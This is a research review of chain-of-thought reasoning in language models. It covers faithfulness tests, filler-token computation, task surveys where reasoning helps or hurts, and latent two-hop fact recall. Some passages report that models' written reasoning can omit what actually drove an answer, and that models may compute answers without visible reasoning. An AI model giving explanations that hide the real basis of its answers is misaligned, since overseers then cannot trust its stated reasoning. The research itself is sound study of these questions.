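On algebra, the reasoning changed more than 60% of the answers and raised accuracy by 15 points. On school science it changed fewer than 10%, so it had little chance to help. Answers can also depend on the reasoning without becoming more accurate. On LogiQA many answers changed, but the model must have replaced wrong answers with other wrong ones, or made nearly as many right answers wrong as it corrected.

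Lanham and colleagues also improved on Wei's test with dots by replacing the reasoning with filler of various lengths, up to the length of the longest chain for each question. Accuracy did not rise on any task and fell slightly on some. In a further test, another model reworded the reasoning without seeing the question, and accuracy stayed almost the same. The gain therefore came from the meaning of the sentences, not their exact wording or length.

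Larger models depended less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of a model with 175 billion. Lanham and colleagues suggest that the larger model could often predict the answer confidently without reasoning.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) is the closest to a replication on recent models. It tests whether individual reasoning steps are necessary in 16 models. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. Models trained to reason with reinforcement learning depended more on their steps. The main tasks were GSM8K and judging whether a film review is positive, and a strong model may well be able to do both without writing out steps. A low percentage also does not show that the whole chain is useless, because removing one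 step can leave the answer unchanged if another step repeats its content.

Tests of this kind are imperfect. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) compares their results with labels that mark individual chains as faithful or unfaithful, using a scale on which 0 is chance agreement and 100 is a perfect match. On logic questions, the test that inserts mistakes scored between 6 and 30 for four models, and the test that cuts the reasoning short scored between −15 and 13. These tests seem better suited to comparing whole tasks than to judging a single chain.

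### A useful step need not be a full account

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues used the examples in a model's prompt to bias it towards a particular answer. According to Lanham and colleagues, the model gave that answer, but its written reasoning justified it in another way and never mentioned the examples.

This does not conflict with the evidence that written steps raise accuracy. A step helps if later passes can use it, even if they also use other information. For example, after writing "John Lennon", a model still has to choose between his two wives. It may pick Yoko Ono because "Imagine" is still in the prompt and many texts connect her with the song. The written step omits this association, but without the step the model might not have arrived at Lennon's wives at all.

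Written reasoning that omits an influence on the answer may still have affected the answer itself. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions a hint planted in the question. Its test replaces the reasoning with three dots while leaving the hint in place. If the answer then changes, the model was using the reasoning as well as the hint.

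A model may write a plausible argument for an answer that was already fixed, in which case the argument cannot correct it. Inserting a serious mistake into the reasoning helps detect this, because a model that still gives the same answer was probably not relying on the reasoning.

### What models can learn to do with dots

The early tests found no benefit from filler, but their models had not been trained to use it. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small four-layer transformers from scratch to test whether they could learn to use filler.

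Their main task, 3SUM, gives the model a list of items with several digits each and asks whether any three add up to zero in every digit position, counting modulo 10. For example, 75, 22 and 13 do, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both make 10. A list of 12 items has 220 possible triples. On lists of that length, models with a row of dots before the answer scored 100%. Models that answered directly scored 66%, close to guessing, even though they went through the training data five times as often as the models with dots.

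Dots suit this problem because the work divides into parts that don't depend on each other's results. At each dot, the network can add one pair of items and check whether a third completes the sum. At the final token, it can check all the dots for a match. To confirm that useful computation happened at the dots, Pfau and colleagues froze most of the network and retrained only its final attention layer to answer with fewer dots, and it reached 98% accuracy with 60% of the dots.

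The models learned to use the dots only with detailed help. Half of their training examples contained dots, and the other half contained the written-out sums of all the pairs. Training on dots alone left accuracy at about 71% on lists of 14 items, no better than direct answers. When the written examples instead used more natural reasoning, in which each result determined what to calculate next, the models failed to use the dots in eight of nine training runs.

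Filler also cannot replace steps that depend on one another. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) studies parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. An idealised transformer needs a number of written steps proportional to the string's length, but the number of dots it would need grows faster than any fixed power of that length. In experiments, transformers trained with dots also did not learn parity on longer strings.

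Pfau and colleagues thought the language models of their time were unlikely to benefit from filler, but some newer models do. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt reports that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's direct-answer accuracy on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51%. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tests 13 models on arithmetic and four-digit multiplication, using the numbers 1 to 100 as filler. Many improved, with the largest gains in Gemini 3 and Claude Opus, but GLM-5 showed no significant gain on either task.

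Some smaller models also gain, though the results don't always suggest that extra computation is the cause. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions after adding spaces, line breaks, full stops or similar tokens. But adding more than 64 copies of a special padding token severely reduced accuracy in all but one of the models. Each added token allows the same amount of computation, so the models must also be reacting to which token is used.

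*Reading Between the Dots* (2026) offers stronger evidence of computation. Filler helped only when it came between the question and the answer, not before the question, as we would expect if the model uses those positions to work on the question. When the researchers inserted the internal states at the filler positions for one question into the model's processing of another, the model switched to the first question's answer.

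In the same study, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 solved 28.7% of systems of equations when answering directly, 39.2% after writing 25 dots and 45.8% after counting to 25. These figures cover only the 71% of attempts in which it produced the filler as instructed. If a written inference of similar length had raised its score to 50%, the gain over direct answers would have been 21 points, but counting alone produced a gain of 17. For recent models, the effect of a step's content is the gain over filler of the same length.

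## Surveys across many tasks: where the gain appears, vanishes or reverses

In experiments on single tasks, the effect of written reasoning ranges from a gain of more than 50 points to a loss. Surveys compare many tasks, so they can show what the tasks that benefit have in common. The largest, *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2025), combines other researchers' results with new experiments.

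### Large gains in mathematics and logic, small ones elsewhere

Sprague and colleagues searched all 4,642 papers from three conferences in 2024 and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network, 12.3 points on mathematics and 6.9 points on logic. Average accuracy on these three types rose from 45.5% to 56.9%. On all other tasks it rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

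Several of the exceptions involve hidden counting or logic. For example, a model can solve one set of navigation problems by counting steps, although they look like a test of spatial reasoning.

The papers use different models and prompts, so Sprague and colleagues also ran their own tests on 20 datasets. They tested 14 models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The table gives the models' average accuracy with no examples in the prompt.

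| Type of task | Direct answer (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic tasks, including formal logic | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge, such as exam questions | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| "Soft" reasoning, such as solving a murder mystery | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

For the last three types, the researchers tested whether each model had a statistically significant gain on each dataset. They found significant gains in 59 of 182 cases, 26 of which were on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU Pro. StrategyQA, whose questions need an unstated inference, was an exception to the general pattern, with significant gains for 10 of the 14 models.

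Models showed no overall gain on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require combining several facts. Their scores averaged 63.5% for direct answers and 62.4% with a chain of thought. GPT-4o gained 3 points, while Qwen 2 72B lost 13. However, MuSiQue was designed as a reading test, with passages that contain the facts, so the result may not carry over to facts a model has to recall.

Adding examples to the prompt changed the size of some gains but rarely changed which tasks gained. The exception was a puzzle about assigning people to teams. Without examples, a chain of thought lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash from 55.2% to 48.8%. With one example, the model scored 54.4% when the example gave only the answer and 90.0% when it included the reasoning. Sprague and colleagues think the example clarified a complicated final step. Even with an example, Qwen 2 72B did worse with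 reasoning than without.

### The equals sign

MMLU covers 57 subjects, so its average gain does not show which questions benefit. To identify them, Sprague and colleagues split the questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. This worked as well as a more elaborate classifier. According to their summary, questions with an equals sign account for as much as 95% of the total gain.

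That figure is close to the top of a wide range. The share was 94% for Llama 3.1 70B, but 58% for GPT-4o, 52% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and only 10% for Llama 2 7B. The median was about 62%. The share was much more consistent on MMLU Pro, at about 80% or higher for every model except one.

Even so, based on the published figures, GPT-4o gained about 23 points on the MMLU questions with an equals sign, which make up only about a tenth of the total, and about 2 points on the rest.

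The equals sign is less useful for deciding in advance whether to ask for reasoning, since it may appear only in the model's output. Splitting questions by this sign partly sorts them by whether the model calculated, and a model may be more likely to write an equation when it can already solve the problem.

### Making a plan and carrying it out

A chain of thought on a mathematical problem sets up the calculation and then carries it out. To separate these steps, Sprague and colleagues had models first write a formal plan, as a Python program for mathematics or as logical formulas for logic. In one condition the model then answered at once, in another it worked through the plan in writing, and in a third a computer program executed the plan. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 70B, with examples in every prompt.

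| Method | GSM8K (%) | GSM8K with larger numbers (%) | ContextHub, simple deductions (%) | FOLIO, logic in everyday language (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct answer | 39.1 | 12.8 | 50.0 | 69.5 |
| Plan, then answer | 42.2 | 15.8 | 53.5 | 72.9 |
| Plan, then written working | 94.7 | 49.7 | 65.5 | 73.9 |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 96.1 | 47.8 | 67.5 | 72.4 |
| Plan, then a solver | 94.4 | 68.0 | 91.7 | 70.0 |

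Writing a plan that correctly laid out everything except the results before answering a word problem raised accuracy on GSM8K by only 3 points. Writing out the working raised it by more than 50 points. This agrees with the earlier finding that writing only an equation did not help LaMDA on the same problems.

The solver did far better than the model's own reasoning on problems with larger numbers and on ContextHub. It did no better on ordinary GSM8K, where the model already made few mistakes, or on FOLIO, where about one in six plans failed to run and the researchers used a random guess instead. Sprague and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is a poor but universal substitute for a solver.

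A training experiment supports the idea that intermediate results matter. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model to solve equations. When trained to list only the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides", the model was no more accurate than one that answered at once. It became more accurate when it was also trained to write the resulting equation, and its accuracy rose the more often it did so.

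### Tasks on which deliberation hurts people

The datasets that Sprague and colleagues used mostly come from research on reasoning, where stating an inference first is unlikely to reduce accuracy much. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) looked for losses on six tasks where psychologists had found that people do worse when they put their thoughts into words. Models also did worse on three of them when they reasoned before answering.

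In the first task, the model sees 15 strings of letters that follow a hidden set of rules and must decide whether a new string follows them. In the second, it sees a face and must pick which of five other pictures shows the same person. In the third, it learns to sort ten vehicles into two classes over repeated rounds, with feedback after each guess. One feature, such as being suited to cold climates, predicts the class 80% of the time, while the licence plate identifies each vehicle exactly.

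| Model | Letter strings: direct / reasoning (%) | Faces: direct / reasoning (%) | Vehicles: rounds needed, direct / reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 87.5 / 64.4 | 64.0 / 51.2 | 2.9 / 12.5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7 / 62.7 | 44.0 / 29.6 | 2.4 / 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9 / 67.7 | 97.8 / 94.8 | 2.3 / 6.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0 / 62.0 | 66.0 / 54.6 | not tested |

Guessing scores 50% on the strings and 20% on the faces. The paper's most striking figure, a 36-point loss on the strings, compares GPT-4o answering directly (94.0%) with a different model, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview (57.7%), on a subset of the problems. GPT-4o scored 62.5% on such a subset when it reasoned first, so most of the difference seems to come from the reasoning.

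On the other three tasks, the models did not consistently show the difficulty that people have. Reasoning raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting contradictions from 53.2% to 93.9% on one dataset, although Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 5 points. Reasoning made no significant difference to accuracy at judging the water level in tilted cups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 10 to 14 points at choosing the best of four apartments from long lists of features. Liu and colleagues suggest that people struggle with this task because they can't remember all the features, whereas the full list remains available to a model.

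They also tested whether results from psychology are a good guide to where models lose accuracy. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 comparisons from Sprague and colleagues' data, and no sample had as large an average loss as their own 50 comparisons. This result somewhat overstates the certainty, because their comparisons come from only six tasks and are not independent. But a 23-point loss on a task chosen in advance is hard to attribute to chance.

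### Inferring a rule from examples

In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning before answering lowered accuracy across a broader group of tasks. They gave 16 models a few pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a rule, then a new input, and had the models either answer at once or reason first. The example pairs contained no reasoning. The nine datasets include coloured grids, lists of numbers and translations into artificial languages.

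Direct answers were 5.1 points more accurate on average (roughly 30% against 25%). More elaborate methods did even worse. Tree-of-thought prompting, in which the model considers several lines of reasoning, reduced accuracy by 9.6 points. On the two datasets where the researchers could vary the number of examples from 3 to 15, the advantage of direct answers grew with that number.

The problem persists in reasoning models. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, close to the 26.5% that DeepSeek-V3 scored with direct answers, and o1-mini averaged 18.7%. They produced about 40 times as much text as the models that answered directly. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a larger gap in games with hidden rules. On one unusual chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored 55–65%, while reasoning models scored under 25%. These comparisons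 are between different models, so differences in training may explain part of the gap.

### Results from 2026

Studies of newer models confirm that the effect varies by task, though they do not repeat the tests with letter strings or faces. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of common-sense puzzles, groups questions by the type of mistake they tend to cause. Extended thinking improved accuracy on questions about what a speaker means in a social setting. It lowered accuracy on some questions about simple physics and some that depend on the scope of a word, where the model sometimes began with the right answer and reached a wrong one after further reasoning.

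*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tests reasoning models on questions about what other people believe. Moderate reasoning worked best, and long reasoning tended to accompany wrong answers. Limiting the length reduced the failures, which suggests that some of the reasoning caused errors and that the correlation didn't arise only because hard questions prompt longer reasoning.

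Large gains also occur outside mathematics. In *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026), switching reasoning on raised accuracy on company policy decisions by 21.8 points. Such decisions probably involve applying explicit rules to a case, which would make them more like formal logic than common sense.

### Why reasoning can lower accuracy

Psychologists attribute some of the human losses to the limits of language. Words capture some details of a face poorly, so describing it may draw attention away from the details that matter. If this explained the models' losses, reasoning should do less harm when the faces are easy to tell apart in words. Liu and colleagues tested this on 100 sets of faces that differed in features such as age and hair colour. GPT-4o scored 61% when it answered directly and 32% after reasoning, a bigger loss than on faces that shared one description.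 The vehicle task also counts against this explanation, because "look up the licence plate" is easy to put into words.

The comparison with people is loose because the models had no delay. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that a replication of the original face experiment found only a fraction of the effect when people described the face immediately after seeing it.

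Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether reasoning weakens a model's reliance on statistical associations in general. They measured how strongly models paired social groups with stereotypes, on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (maximum bias). Reasoning reduced the score of Claude Opus 4.1 from 0.59 to 0.18, but barely changed the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. It did not similarly reduce associations unrelated to social groups, so it seems unlikely to weaken reliance on associations in general.

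Reasoning may also lower accuracy by putting too much text between the examples and the answer. Zheng and colleagues tested this by having six models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the recitation got longer. When they moved a model's reasoning to before the examples, accuracy was higher than with ordinary chain of thought but still lower than with direct answers. Distance therefore matters, but on two datasets recitation lowered accuracy less than reasoning did, even when the recitation was longer. Something in the content of the reasoning must therefore lower accuracy too.

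The most likely cause of the loss is a wrong inference that the model then follows. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o wrote that all the strings had seven letters, although several had five or six. It then rejected a valid string for having only six. On the vehicle task, GPT-4o with reasoning got stuck at eight of the ten vehicles, the number that fit the general rule. When the prompt told it to check first for a matching licence plate, it learned all ten in 14 of 15 trials, in an average of 3.6 rounds. The model was still reasoning in writing, so neither writing nor the extra text can have caused most of the original loss.

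Better instructions do not always help this much. For the letter strings, Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to look at pairs of adjacent letters, a sensible method, but its accuracy rose only to 68.4%, far below its accuracy when answering directly. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that models were worse at working out a rule than at applying a given one. Every rule in their tests can be put into words, so the difficult part is finding it.

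How much a wrong step affects the model's answer depends on what the step contains. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), a small Qwen model answered 82% of 150 common-sense questions correctly when given written reasoning. When the researchers corrupted the last step, which states the answer, accuracy fell to 29%. Corrupting the step before it had no effect. Nadgir and colleagues found a similar dependence on stated results. They sometimes replaced the next operation in a model's working with a random one, a change that a careful solver could undo. With a 20% chance of replacement at each operation, the model that restated the equation every time solved 333 problems, compared with 473 for the one that never restated it. Without the replacements, restating had made the model more accurate.

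A model can also answer correctly after stating a wrong inference. On one of Zheng and colleagues' artificial languages, models answered 16.7% of questions correctly after reasoning, but they found the rule and applied it correctly on only 5.3%. For many of the other correct answers, the models probably relied on the same unwritten pattern matching that produces direct answers.

Together, the experiments suggest that wrong inferences are the main cause of harm and that distance from the examples is a smaller one. Very long reasoning may also do harm, since accuracy often rises with length and then falls. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes two competing explanations for the fall: errors that build up with each step, and limits on how much text the model can attend to.

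### What the averages hide

Task labels are too coarse to predict the effect on a particular question. Sprague and colleagues' category of logical reasoning, which gained 6.9 points in the published papers, includes both deducing a conclusion from rules and inferring a rule from examples. Zheng and colleagues found losses when models had to infer the rule, with the largest on grids and other symbolic material. Accuracy on "symbolic" tasks can therefore rise or fall, depending on whether the model has to apply a rule or discover it.

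A single dataset can contain both gains and losses. MuSR, which Sprague and colleagues class as soft reasoning, has three parts. Qwen 2 72B gained 16 points on murder mysteries and 16 on tracking where people think objects are, but lost 9 on assigning people to teams. The model's average across all soft reasoning rose by 1 point.

*Agaram 2.5B* (2026) gives a smaller example from a 40-question test of a new Tamil-language model. Three worked examples raised the number of correct answers from 14 to 17, which was not a significant gain. But the arithmetic score rose from 3 to 11 out of 12, so the score on the other 28 questions must have fallen from 11 to 6.

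The gains in the 110 papers could also be inflated, because researchers are more likely to publish a prompting method that works. Sprague and colleagues' own runs avoid that problem, but the runs used popular datasets, and a model that has memorised some of the answers will do unusually well without reasoning. The runs also left out long planning problems, on which the value of written reasoning is disputed. Liu and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected reasoning to do harm. None of these samples can show how often reasoning helps or hurts on the questions people ordinarily ask.

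Finally, the surveys do not measure whether a model has learned the facts that each question requires, and questions that require a fact it hasn't learned bring the average gain closer to zero. A small gain on common-sense or knowledge questions could therefore mean that stating a step rarely helps, or that it helps a lot on the minority of questions where the model has learned every fact but fails to combine them.

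## Two-hop questions about real-world facts

Researchers can test that minority directly with two-hop questions, by counting only the questions for which a model knows both facts. In the strictest such test, the best models of 2024 failed on more than nine in ten questions when they answered without writing out their reasoning, and writing it out fixed most of the failures. Some newer models can combine the facts without written reasoning far more often.

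### The compositionality gap

In work first published in 2022, Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 models nearly 8,700 two-hop questions about celebrities, such as the calling code of the country where a person was born, or the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the person's birth year. The compositionality gap, which is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong when it can answer a separate question about each fact correctly, was about 40%.

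The gap did not shrink as the models grew. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) reports that larger GPT-3 models improved faster on the single questions than on the two-hop ones, though they still answered more two-hop questions in total. Suppose a small model can answer both single questions for 300 out of 1,000 two-hop questions, and a large model can do so for 600. With a gap of 40%, the small model gets 180 of those two-hop questions right and the large one 360, but only because the large one can recall more facts. The survey concludes that reasoning ability does not depend on model size, but one family of models and one kind of question are limited evidence for that.

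Press and colleagues also proposed a remedy called self-ask. Examples in the prompt show the model how to write a follow-up question, answer it, and repeat until it can answer the original question. Asked to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", the model would write "Who performed Imagine?", answer "John Lennon", and then ask who Lennon's spouse was. According to the survey, self-ask scored a few percentage points higher than an ordinary chain of thought on three sets of multi-hop questions. Since an ordinary chain of thought also names the intermediate entity, writing out the sub-question seems to improve accuracy only slightly.

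In another version of self-ask, a search engine answers the follow-up questions and can supply facts the model never learned. Any further gain is therefore weak evidence of how well the model combines facts it knows.

Models also fail to combine facts across languages. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) finds that models get up to 18% of multilingual two-hop questions wrong after answering the sub-questions correctly. It tests a more controlled variant of self-ask, in which the researchers write the sub-questions. The model answers the first, the researchers insert that answer into the second, and the model sees both questions and answers before it gives a final answer.

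The 18% failure rate and the 40% gap are hard to compare because the questions differ so much. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* notes that later studies found the failures were inconsistent across subject areas and experimental settings. One likely reason is that models can answer some two-hop questions without combining the two facts.

### Questions without shortcuts

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when the United States was the host. A model may give the right answer without working out the year, either because it has often seen her name near "United States" or because "United States" often follows the words "the country of".

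The researchers estimated how common the first kind of shortcut might be by searching a public collection of training texts for documents that mentioned both the celebrity and the answer to each question Press and colleagues had used. They found at least one such document for 85% of the questions. The share was 100% for questions about a country's capital, but only 21% for questions about its name in Urdu. These figures show where a shortcut was possible, but a model may not have learned it from a single document. Some matches must also be accidental. The share was also 100% for questions about a country's latitude, rounded to a whole number, and a small number can easily appear in a long text about a celebrity.

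Yang and colleagues then built a stricter dataset, SOCRATES, from facts in the public database Wikidata. Each question links two facts through a country, a city, a university or a year. They left out questions whose subject and answer were obviously connected, such as a person and an event that took place in that person's home country. They also left out people and universities whose names reveal the country, as "University of Washington" does. To find these, they asked two other models to guess the country from the name alone.

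The main filter removed every question whose subject and answer appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. The researchers also removed some of the questions about years, which outnumbered all the others, and ended up with 7,232.

Yang and colleagues also excluded cases in which the model being tested gave the correct answer even without the key details in the question. For example, one model correctly answered "Einstein" when asked who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year the actress Turid Balke was born (1921), but it gave the same answer when the question named neither a person nor a year. Correct answers were excluded too if the model mentioned the intermediate entity, here 1921, before answering.

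This check lowers the scores somewhat, because it removes correct answers that a model might have guessed but keeps wrong answers to similar questions. The effect is limited, though. GPT-4o got 438 questions right directly, or 7.6% of those that counted, so about 5,800 counted and about 1,500 did not. Even if GPT-4o had answered all of those 1,500 by combining the facts, its score would have been only about 26%.

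Scores for answering directly were about three times as high on a dataset with almost the same mix of questions but no protections against shortcuts. A test without these protections can therefore make stating the intermediate step look much less useful than it is.

### Countries and years

The researchers tested 41 models. On questions for which GPT-4o knew both facts, its score rose from 7.6% when answering directly to 92.8% when it wrote out its reasoning. Hardly any model reasoned its way to a wrong answer on a question it had answered correctly without reasoning.

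The direct score is low overall, but it varies widely by type of question. When the intermediate entity was a country, GPT-4o answered 84.5% of questions correctly without first writing the country, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 82.6%. When the entity was a year, they answered only 5.7% and 6.7% correctly. A typical country question asks for the national anthem of the country where a university is located, and a typical year question asks who won a Nobel Prize in the year someone was born.

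Years link the facts in 6,975 of the 7,232 questions (96%) and countries in only 166, so the overall score almost entirely reflects performance on the year questions. If most of the questions had used countries instead, the same models would have seemed good at combining facts, and stating the intermediate step could have raised GPT-4o's score by at most about 16 points. However, the country result is based on few questions, and most of them ask for an anthem or a numeric country code.

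Shortcuts do not seem to explain the high scores for countries. When Yang and colleagues removed every country question whose subject and answer appeared together in a Google search, the scores of the five models with enough questions left fell by an average of only 3% of their earlier level. They speculate that training texts combine facts about countries more often, which would give models practice in connecting them. This explanation resembles the argument by Prystawski and colleagues that stating an intermediate step helps most when the training texts don't connect the facts directly, but no one has tested it on the texts these models learned from.

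Yang and colleagues could rule out memorised answers more firmly with OLMo 7B, because its developers have published its training texts and hundreds of versions saved during training. They found 110 questions for which the model could at some point recall both facts, the subject and answer never appeared in the same training sequence, and the model was probably not guessing. At some point in training it answered 13 of them correctly, and in 12 cases it had learned both facts first. Even a small model can therefore combine facts directly, but it rarely does.

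Larger models were only slightly better at answering without writing their reasoning. On questions where both models knew the facts, GPT-4o scored 6.7 points higher than GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 2.4 points higher than the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. Size made much more difference when the models could write their reasoning.

To test whether the instruction to reason is enough by itself, Yang and colleagues also told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to think step by step only internally, and hinted that it should work out the person's birth year and use it. The model still scored only 6.1%, so being told which step to take did not help unless it could write the result.

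The intermediate entity that the model wrote also had to be right. Of the questions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got wrong after written reasoning, 96% contained a wrong intermediate entity. This is odd, since the test includes only questions for which the model had named that entity correctly when asked for it alone. The high percentage suggests that the model almost always got the second hop right once it had written the right entity, and that the remaining errors came from recalling the first fact less reliably inside a longer task.

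### From two hops to four

Greenblatt found much higher direct scores in tests published after the release of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. For each question, the model has to recall a number, such as a person's age at death, an element's atomic number or a state's number of seats in Congress, and then use it to identify something else. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.

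A three-hop question might use the number to identify an American state by when it joined the union, then ask for the state's flower. Greenblatt chose facts with little connection to each other, so a model is unlikely to have seen the complete question or its answer. The dataset also avoids phrases that almost name the intermediate entity. For example, Andrew Johnson is so often described as "the 17th US president" that asking for the 17th president's birthday would be closer to one hop than two.

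The model had to reply with the answer alone, and Greenblatt counted a reply as wrong if anything else came first, apart from a few fixed phrases such as "the answer is". The table gives direct accuracy with and without filler (the numbers from 1 to 300).

| Model | Two hops, no filler (%) | Two hops, filler (%) | Three hops, no filler (%) | Three hops, filler (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |
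| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |

GPT-4, an older model, scored 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three in its best setting. Always giving the most common answer would score under 5%, so the three-hop scores of GPT-4, and of Opus 4 without filler, don't show any ability to answer these questions. On four hops, every model was at or near chance. Opus 4.5, though newer, did worse than Opus 4 on direct answers.

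Greenblatt's figures suggest that models reach a limit on the number of hops, rather than just failing at the same rate on each one. If Gemini 3 Pro had a 60% chance of completing each hop after the first, it would answer 60% of two-hop questions, 36% of three-hop questions and about 22% of four-hop questions. It scored 34% on three-hop questions, close to that prediction, but far below 22% on four-hop questions. Longer questions may contain harder facts, but we would also expect a steep drop if the network ran out of layers for another lookup.

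Accuracy depends on which facts the questions use, as well as on the number of hops. Switching to an easier set of two-hop questions, about better-known facts, raised Opus 4's accuracy with filler from 31% to 52% but lowered Gemini 3 Pro's from 60% to 53%. Gemini 3 Pro may have been unusually good at recalling award winners, whom the easier set left out, or its results may have been unstable.

Gemini's scores are less certain than the other models' because it may have reasoned without showing it. Greenblatt gave it 20 worked examples with every question, which made it reason much less often, though this unusual set-up may also have lowered its accuracy. Serious hidden reasoning is less likely because Gemini failed on four-hop questions, which such reasoning should have made easy, and because letting it write much longer replies barely changed its accuracy.

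### Recalling facts in sequence and in parallel

In January 2023 the AI researcher Leo Gao asked whether, by 2026, language models would be able to add the atomic number of uranium to Euler's age at death without using a chain of thought. The answer is 92 + 76 = 168. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly in all 128 of Greenblatt's trials.

Gao's harder question was which element has an atomic number equal to Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 never got it right. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly in 20% of trials without filler and 80% with it.

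Both questions require the model to recall and add two numbers, but in the harder one it must then use the sum to look up an element. Greenblatt built a larger set of questions of each type. Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% when it had to give the sum and 7.3% when it had to name the element. Gemini 3 Pro scored 89.0% and 36.0%. The facts in the two sets differed a little, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap. A model can recall both numbers in parallel, but it cannot look up the element until it has their sum. Stating the sum first would leave a single lookup, which models rarely get wrong.

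Sequential lookups are much easier when the facts are in the prompt. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, so that it only had to match entries, and repeated the question and the tables. The model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions.

Smaller models can fail even then. The task with three birth years states all the facts in seven short sentences, but *Physics of Language Models* reports that transformers with 8 billion parameters scored about 50% on it, against 33.3% for guessing. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text. Changing the wording, answer format and network design did not make the models reliable.

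### Filler, repetition and worked examples

Repeating the question several times raised accuracy about as much as filler did. For the models that Greenblatt could test at many settings, two-hop accuracy rose smoothly with more repeats or more filler. Filler closes part of the gap between answering directly and reasoning in writing first. Gemini 3 Pro gained 14 points from counting, which left it about 37 points below the 96.8% that Opus 4.5 scored with written reasoning. Greenblatt doesn't give Gemini's score with written reasoning, but it is probably similar.

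Repeating the question might help because a transformer reads from left to right. It processes the first words of a question without access to the last ones, but when it reads a second copy, it already has the complete question. In the Imagine example, the model reads "spouse" before the words that identify whose spouse is meant. This explanation does not apply to counting, and Greenblatt did not test it.

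Repeating the question can also replace worked examples. On the questions that ask for the sum of two facts, Opus 4.5 with no examples scored 64.7% with one copy of the question and 84.7% with five repeats. Adding ten examples to the five repeats raised its score only to 85.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 did better with repeats alone than with repeats and examples, and Greenblatt does not know why.

This result shows that part of the benefit of examples can come from something other than learning a pattern from them. If adding ten examples produces a gain of 20 points, repeating the question might have produced the same gain. The result does not show whether a model needs examples of a stated step, because the examples contained only questions and answers.

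### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, Subramani published a small, informal test on the forum LessWrong comparing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its GPT-5.6 Sol. Subramani wrote 24 prompts, told both models to give the final answer in their first token, and ran each prompt at least 20 times, for 540 samples per model. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any sample.

Several prompts are longer or shorter versions of one question. The shortest starts from Belgrade and asks for the inventor its airport is named after, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and the element with that atomic number. The longer versions describe Belgrade indirectly. In the table, each fact to recall is one step, and so is counting the letters.

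| Starting point | Steps | GPT-6 Astra (%) | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | Samples per model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| The last national capital down the Danube | 4 | 70 | 0 | 50 |
| The same capital, with the river described as the longest through Ulm | 5 | 62 | 4 | 50 |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

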